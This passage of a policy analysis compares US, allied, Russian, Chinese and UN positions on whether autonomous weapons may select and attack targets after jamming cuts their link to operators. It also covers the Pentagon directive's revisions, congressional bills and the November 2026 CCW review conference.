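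The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is also looser than the one for bases and crewed ships, because it does not mention intercepting time-critical or saturation attacks. A gun on an uncrewed boat might therefore qualify even if the threat is slow enough for a person to handle.

All these exemptions depend on an operator being able to intervene, which may be impossible if the stop command has to travel over the jammed link. A developer seeking an exemption for a robot that fires while jammed would probably have to provide another way to stop it, such as a switch for nearby soldiers or a second radio.

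The table applies both versions to an armed ground robot that has lost its link.

| What the robot does while jammed | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| attacks only targets its operator had already selected | no senior review | no senior review, if it has no autonomous mode |
| shoots down drones that attack the robot itself | senior review | no senior review if an operator can still stop it; otherwise senior review |
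| shoots down drones that attack soldiers in an open field | senior review | senior review |
| selects and attacks enemy machine-gun crews | senior review | senior review |

The third row shows an odd gap in the exemptions. A supervised robot may protect itself or a base without senior review, but no exemption mentions soldiers on foot. A well-built trench might count as an installation with personnel, but a platoon crossing a field would not. Weapons that protect such a platoon therefore need senior review, even though soldiers on foot have the most to lose from a jammed gun. The danger of hitting them by mistake is a reason for the extra scrutiny.

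A weapon exempt from the senior review still goes through testing, legal review and the normal purchasing process. Officials must also record why it is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding.

### Whether the rules amount to a ban

Readers have disagreed since 2012 about how restrictive the directive is. Human Rights Watch argued in 2013 that it was in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, though a temporary one with loopholes, including senior officials' power to waive it. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 version, describes it as a procedure that required senior officials to examine any new use closely before the armed forces built the weapon. He says the Pentagon neither banned autonomous weapons nor gave them general approval.

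The text supports Scharre. Neither version contains a prohibition that senior approval cannot lift, and the Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". Human Rights Watch had a point about the practical effect, however, because an approval procedure that nobody attempts works much like a ban. A programme manager who must persuade three of the most senior people in the Pentagon, twice, may well prefer to build something else.

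This may be one reason for the 2023 rewrite. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for limits on weapons, thought that the Pentagon wanted to clarify the review so that autonomous weapons would be easier to develop. Breaking Defense, a military news site, took a similar view, reporting that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a new working group to guide programme managers, but imposed no major new limits. Scharre also saw continuity in the revision, and pointed out the added limit on area. Human Rights Watch judged the new version inadequate because it asks for appropriate human judgement rather than the meaningful human control that the organisation wants, and because a policy that one government can rewrite cannot replace a treaty.

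Human Rights Watch's case is stronger on link loss than it is in general. The 2012 text included an assurance, subject to an exception, that a jammed American robot would not start choosing targets. In the 2023 text, the only safeguard against this is that officials might refuse approval.

### What officials say about the loop

In June 2026 a Pentagon official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that Directive 3000.09 maintains that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the armed forces use autonomous capabilities. The official also said department policy ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

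The directive contains no such rule, and Horowitz has called the omission deliberate. One section explains how to get an autonomous weapon approved. The Congressional Research Service adds that human judgement requires broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it.

The official may have used "in the loop" to mean only that a person in the chain of command decided to use the weapon and answers for it. The statement would then be compatible with the directive, but it would also cover a drone that searches for targets on its own after launch. The statement may also accurately describe what US forces do today. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, but also no direct denial from the Pentagon. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether they are developing any.

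So US policy requires a person to exercise judgement over the use of force, and it requires senior approval before most weapons may select targets for themselves. For conventional weapons, it does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who selects each target and orders each attack. A soldier who relies on the official's statement and expects a jammed robot to hold fire could be badly mistaken if the robot has passed the review. Conversely, a commander who has heard that human control is optional may not realise that his robot is approved only as a semi-autonomous weapon.

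### The order to update the directive

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the secretary of defense (called the secretary of war in the memorandum) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. No new text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may still have acted, since it could have told the defence committees about a change before publishing it, or put some of the guidance in the classified annex that the memorandum also ordered.

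Most of the memorandum is about adopting AI faster. It blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the armed forces down, and it contains no requirement for a human in the loop. But one of its conditions for the new directive is that all AI adopted by national security agencies must be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor how a system operates and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a weapon that has lost its link to jamming. Officials could resolve this by counting limits set before launch as a form of control, as Wood does, or by requiring a weapon to stop when monitoring ends. The choice would matter more to soldiers in a jammed sector than most of what has dominated the public debate.

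That debate began before the memorandum. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes removing safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls the measures unprecedented. The dispute turned an obscure policy document into a political issue. When the order came to rewrite the document, some Democrats in Congress suspected that the administration meant to weaken it. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Republican Senator Mike Rounds worried more about pace and expected any policy to be out of date within six months.

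Horowitz was less concerned about the update, because he trusts the armed forces to insist on weapons that work reliably. That trust is partly reasonable, since commanders have strong reasons to avoid a robot that shoots their own troops, but they have less reason to be careful about errors that harm only people on the other side. Horowitz would still like Congress to require by law that a human make the decision to use force.

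Specialists have asked for different changes to the text. Just Security has called on the Pentagon to explain how tightly an operator must define a specific target group, which would help to settle whether drones may hunt for tanks that have scattered since the operator selected them. A clear answer, such as that the authority to attack lapses once the formation breaks up, would partly replace the deleted 2012 sentence.

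CSIS would widen the directive's scope to include software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike without a human operator. It argues that such software is itself an autonomous weapon system, even though it runs on a computer far from the drone it commands. This matters for link loss, although supporters of the idea do not spell out why. If headquarters software picks a target and sends it to a drone shortly before the signal fails, the drone is only attacking a target it was given. A reviewer who looked at the drone alone might see nothing autonomous in it, so the review needs to establish whether a person or a program chose the target. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would also widen the directive, by having the Pentagon revise it to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls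 on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, which quotes one analyst who calls this a "big change".

### Putting the rules into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its own version of the bill, which it completed on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons, but wanted to write the existing review process into law and say more about what human judgement requires. Weapons would have to allow human operators to supervise them, give those operators adequate monitoring data and ways to intervene or end an engagement, have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. NOTUS, however, reported that the bill still falls short of explaining what human judgement would look like in planning attacks.

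The list could be much stricter than the directive when a weapon loses its communications link. If a weapon must allow supervision and intervention throughout an attack, hardly any weapon could select targets after losing contact with its operator. If it only has to include the equipment for supervision, a robot whose radio was jammed could still comply. The committee's requirement for fail-safe mechanisms suggests the strict reading, but a fail-safe that depends on manual control is little use when the operator is out of contact. Lawmakers who want weapons to hold fire by default could reuse the Pentagon's 2012 wording, which explicitly covered lost communications.

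The bill would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of what weapons did during jamming would help fill one of the largest gaps in the public evidence. The Pentagon's operational testing office would be responsible for checking that weapons work against realistic enemies, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

Senators offered several rival bills in June 2026, including Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. In December, Congress was still working on the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

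The Pentagon is building an organisation that will want to use such weapons in large numbers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operational capability. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if legislation does not come.

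The plan does not change who may approve an autonomous weapon. As a combatant command, the new headquarters would still need senior approval to use or modify weapons outside their permitted category. But it is also meant to have powers like those of an armed service, possibly including buying its own weapons. The directive assigns a buyer's duties, such as testing, legal review and submitting weapons for approval, to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. Unless the update adds the new command to that list, or another organisation buys on its behalf, nobody will clearly be responsible for submitting its weapons for senior review.

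## Policy in other armed forces and in treaty talks

A British or Ukrainian platoon might depend on the same kind of gun vehicle as an American one, but its government has probably published much less about what the vehicle may do when jammed. Most governments have taken some position on whether a person must order each attack, but few have a public rule for a weapon that loses its communications link, or a separate rule for defence. They have stated their positions mainly in short policy papers and in statements to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

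### Britain, Australia and NATO

British policy seems to have become more permissive. In 2014 Lord Astor told Parliament that a person authorised every release of weapons in British operations. The defence ministry's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be either real-time supervision or operating limits that people set beforehand, so the policy could allow a weapon that nobody can contact. The two statements are not quite comparable, because Lord Astor was describing operations at the time and the 2022 policy also covers future weapons.

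The 2022 policy has no rule for link loss. A British commander could have a weapon hold fire by default in a village and authorise fire in advance at sea, and comply with the policy in both cases. The policy also does not repeat Lord Astor's partial exception for defensive systems such as Phalanx.

In a 2019 paper for the expert group, Australia described a "system of control" that builds up over a weapon's life through design, testing, legal review, training, rules of engagement and the orders for a particular mission. Under this system, a person need not approve each attack if the earlier controls are sound. The paper sets no standard behaviour for a weapon that loses its communications link, so the weapon's response would depend on its design and orders.

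NATO has no common rule on autonomous weapons. The closest is the "governability" principle in its 2021 AI strategy, which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principle does not mention lost communications, and it is hard to satisfy if the stop command cannot get through. The allies would struggle to agree on anything more specific. Belgium is one of seven states that led the push for a treaty on autonomous weapons, while the United States and Türkiye oppose one.

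### China, Russia and Israel

China has come closest to a public answer on link loss, though only indirectly. Its 2022 paper for the expert group divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. People must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, which they cannot do if jamming has cut it off. The paper gave unacceptable weapons five features: they are lethal, they carry out their whole task without human involvement, nobody can stop them once they have started, their effects are indiscriminate, and they can learn and develop beyond what people expect. If China requires all five, as it appears to, a jammed gun vehicle that attacks machine-gun crews but does not learn fits neither category, and a ban on unacceptable weapons would cover almost nothing an army is likely to build.

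Russia accepts that people must control these weapons but rejects any outside standard for how they do it. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that states should decide the specific forms and methods of control, according to a machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Earlier Russian papers listed limits on targets, time and area, and the ability to intervene and deactivate, as possible forms of control. Russia treats none of these as compulsory, so its declared position could allow both a weapon that holds fire by default and one that searches for new targets. If Ukrainian intelligence is right, the V2U drone is an example of the second.

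Israel has told the expert group that human judgement will always be part of the process, applied over a weapon's whole life cycle. This does not promise that a person will order each attack, which would be hard to reconcile with the radar-hunting Harpy that Israeli industry makes. Israel's best-known automated defences, Iron Dome and Trophy, fire at munitions, but fielding them does not amount to declaring a rule about defence.

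### Ukraine

Ukraine appears to have published no general rule on any of these points, though it signed a declaration on responsible military AI at an international summit in 2026. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, including Britain but not the United States or China. Supporting shared principles does little to settle what a drone should do when its signal drops. CSIS found that, in practice, many Ukrainian drones continue attacking a target that a pilot has already chosen.

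At least one Ukrainian trial reportedly went further. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets and that in the selected area "we know everything will be dead". People had apparently chosen the area but not the soldiers. If so, the trial contradicts experts who said in August 2026 that they knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. But the claim comes from a manufacturer, and a single trial is not evidence of national policy.

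Castellanos-Jankiewicz also writes that such machines killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and links to a news report about Russian attack-drone software. If both accounts are accurate, weapons have already selected people as targets on both sides of the front, and neither government has publicly explained when it allows this.

### Two phrases for human control

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Those who use it generally want a person to understand the weapon and the situation, and to be able to influence each attack. The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" emerged later in the expert group as a possible compromise. "Context-appropriate" lets the requirement vary with the weapon and its surroundings. Including "judgement" matters because a person can exercise it before launch, while "control" suggests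 influence that continues afterwards.

Under a strict version of meaningful human control, such as ICRAC's, a weapon that has lost its link could carry out only attacks that a person had already ordered. Wood's looser version would let it select new targets within limits that its commander understood and set in advance. The longer phrase could lead to either result. For example, it might allow a missile at sea to fly on without contact but require real-time human control of a gun vehicle in a village. But a government that wants the vehicle to keep shooting after losing contact can call its arrangements appropriate to the context. Both phrases need more detailed rules to settle what a weapon may do once its link is lost.

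Even committed campaigners have sometimes treated the two phrases as interchangeable. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) put an earlier version of the longer phrase in brackets after "meaningful human control" and opposed any weapon that lacked it. The legal force of the surrounding sentence probably matters more than the choice of phrase. A draft from November 2024 prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Thirteen months later, the draft said only that such judgement and control "is needed" and that states "should" ensure it.

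The chair also moved the phrase from a part of the draft about existing law to the measures specific to autonomous weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* explains. This makes it harder to argue that the law of armed conflict already requires human control in this form. If the law does not, a state that lets its weapons select targets while jammed breaks no rule on human control until it accepts a new one.

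### What the draft would mean for a jammed weapon

The expert group, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. It worked from a draft, known as the rolling text, that the chair kept revising. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version dated 18 December, contains several measures that are relevant to link loss, but it does not mention jamming or lost communications.

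| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Likely effect on a weapon that has lost its link |
|---|---|
| limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | it may continue only within limits that people set beforehand |
| prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission without a person | it may not give itself more time or a larger area |
| ensure timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | an automatic shut-off may be enough if no stop command can reach it |
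| keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects | it may attack a tank, but arguably not riflemen |

Because the December wording uses "and/or", a timer that disables the gun after ten minutes could satisfy the measure. If operators always had to be able to switch the weapon off, it would have to stop fighting as soon as it lost contact. A six-hour timer might also satisfy the measure, because the draft sets no maximum. A separate provision would prohibit using a weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires, which might rule out six hours in a village but not on an empty stretch of sea.

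The last measure in the table is the most important for infantry. It would have discouraged armed forces from letting a gun choose human targets when its communications were jammed, while still allowing it to engage an enemy tank. The July 2026 draft no longer contained this restriction, which prompted part of the ICRC's criticism in August. The draft did require weapons' targeting functions to be predictable and reliable, and it called for tests in realistic and variable environments. Testers could reasonably take this to include jamming, but they were not obliged to.

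The chair circulated another revision on 3 September, the day before the talks ended. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he had deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters because some delegations objected to "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Britain called the revised text clearer and more concise, and Australia was broadly supportive. The paragraphs on the human role were the most relevant to link loss, but the chair moved them to an informal meeting that evening, so there is little public record of how states negotiated them.

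States adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September. It kept a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures for carrying it out. But Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The December list therefore shows what states were discussing rather than what they finally accepted.

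### Which weapons the text covers

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines how the September report describes these weapons. The description covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by an operator. The chair put on record that this depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it for. US policy, by contrast, relies heavily on intent. An Altius drone that waits for an operator's approval may count as semi-autonomous in the United States, but it would probably fall within the UN description if it can carry out a whole attack by itself. A gun vehicle with a fallback mode for when its link is jammed would also fall within it, even while the link works.

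Both approaches leave out weapons that attack a specific group of targets. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, and gave the example of a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the weapon chooses among them, the weapon is autonomous. The Pentagon draws almost the same line between a formation of tanks and a model of tank. Both distinctions leave open what happens when the formation scatters.

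The word "combination" could make the UN description cover more than the US directive does. If headquarters software picks a drone's target, the software and drone together could form an autonomous weapon under the UN description, even if the drone alone would not. EJIL: Talk! warns that the wording might also cover sensors and other equipment that only have the potential to contribute to an attack. In a large network, it might be impossible to say in advance which pieces belong to the weapon.

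The December draft contains no general exemption for defence, although it leaves open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". The requirement that a system be capable of causing loss of life could exclude an interceptor that can destroy only uncrewed drones. A machine gun firing at a drone would still be covered, because it can also kill people. According to SIPRI, China, Israel, Russia and the United States had insisted on keeping the word "lethal".

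Before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated its understanding that one of the measures on human control allowed autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised earlier, "including for self-protection and navigation". It also said that the text did not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Under this interpretation, a jammed vehicle could defend itself if its commander had authorised this before the mission. This is Türkiye's own interpretation, and its statement does not show that other states accept it. It is also unclear from the statement whether self-protection covers soldiers standing beside the vehicle.

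### Reasons for opposing a binding rule

The opposition is long-standing, but its members have changed. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, listed the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the states that resisted a ban. By September 2026, Britain was asking for a new mandate that built on the expert group's report and could win broad support, but did not commit itself to a treaty. China wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. Türkiye said the group's work should not lead to a legally binding instrument.

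Russia argues that existing law already applies in full and that nobody has shown a need for further restrictions. It also argues that autonomous weapons have large military advantages and can reduce the harm that attacks cause, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In an earlier General Assembly vote, it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in opposing a resolution on military AI. It objected that the resolution could lead to global governance of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Türkiye wants to protect research and its defence industry.

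Communications loss does not appear in these public explanations, although Horowitz relies on it and it is one of the better military arguments against requiring a live operator. If a government made this argument in Geneva, it would have to explain which weapons it wants to continue attacking after they lose their link, and against whom. That might lead to a more useful negotiation than a general dispute over whether existing law is adequate.

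Supporters of a treaty reply that states wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria adds that separate national approaches and interpretations could undermine international law, and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate will not resolve the remaining disputes. National approaches to link loss could diverge in this way. Two allied armies could field similar gun vehicles, one that holds fire when jammed and one that searches for targets, and troops fighting beside both would have to know which was which. A treaty could prevent this only if its text covered lost communications, and the December draft did not.

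### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. At the seventh review conference in Geneva in November, a clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. A dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number in favour of a binding instrument at 98 midway through the conference, though according to JURIST, that count includes states that were only open to negotiating one.

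Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the plan was scaled back. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". Supporters made further concessions through Friday night. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still called for negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty, but his account of the result matches JURIST's.

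The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate is some progress, because the group previously had to formulate elements of a possible instrument and must now draft the instrument itself. But Russia or the United States can still block a binding text at the end, and Løvold concludes that states serious about new law will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Until such law exists, armed forces will continue to set their own rules for what a weapon may do when its communications are jammed.

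The table compares declared positions only. "None stated" means that the policy papers and statements discussed contain no such rule, though classified orders may.

| | Must a person order each attack? | What may a weapon do after link loss? | Does defence have different rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | no, but most weapons that select targets need senior approval | an approved autonomous weapon may continue within its limits | yes, some supervised defences skip senior review |
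| United Kingdom | no; limits set in advance can be enough | none stated | none stated in the 2022 policy |
| Australia | no; control builds up over the weapon's life | none stated | none stated |
| NATO | no common rule | none stated, but allies should be able to deactivate a misbehaving system | none stated |
| China | not expressly, but people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time | none stated; a weapon nobody can suspend is not "acceptable" | none stated |
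| Russia | no; each state chooses its form of control | left to each state | none stated |
| Israel | no; human judgement applies over the whole life cycle | none stated | none stated |
| Ukraine | no published general rule apparent | no published general rule apparent | no published general rule apparent |
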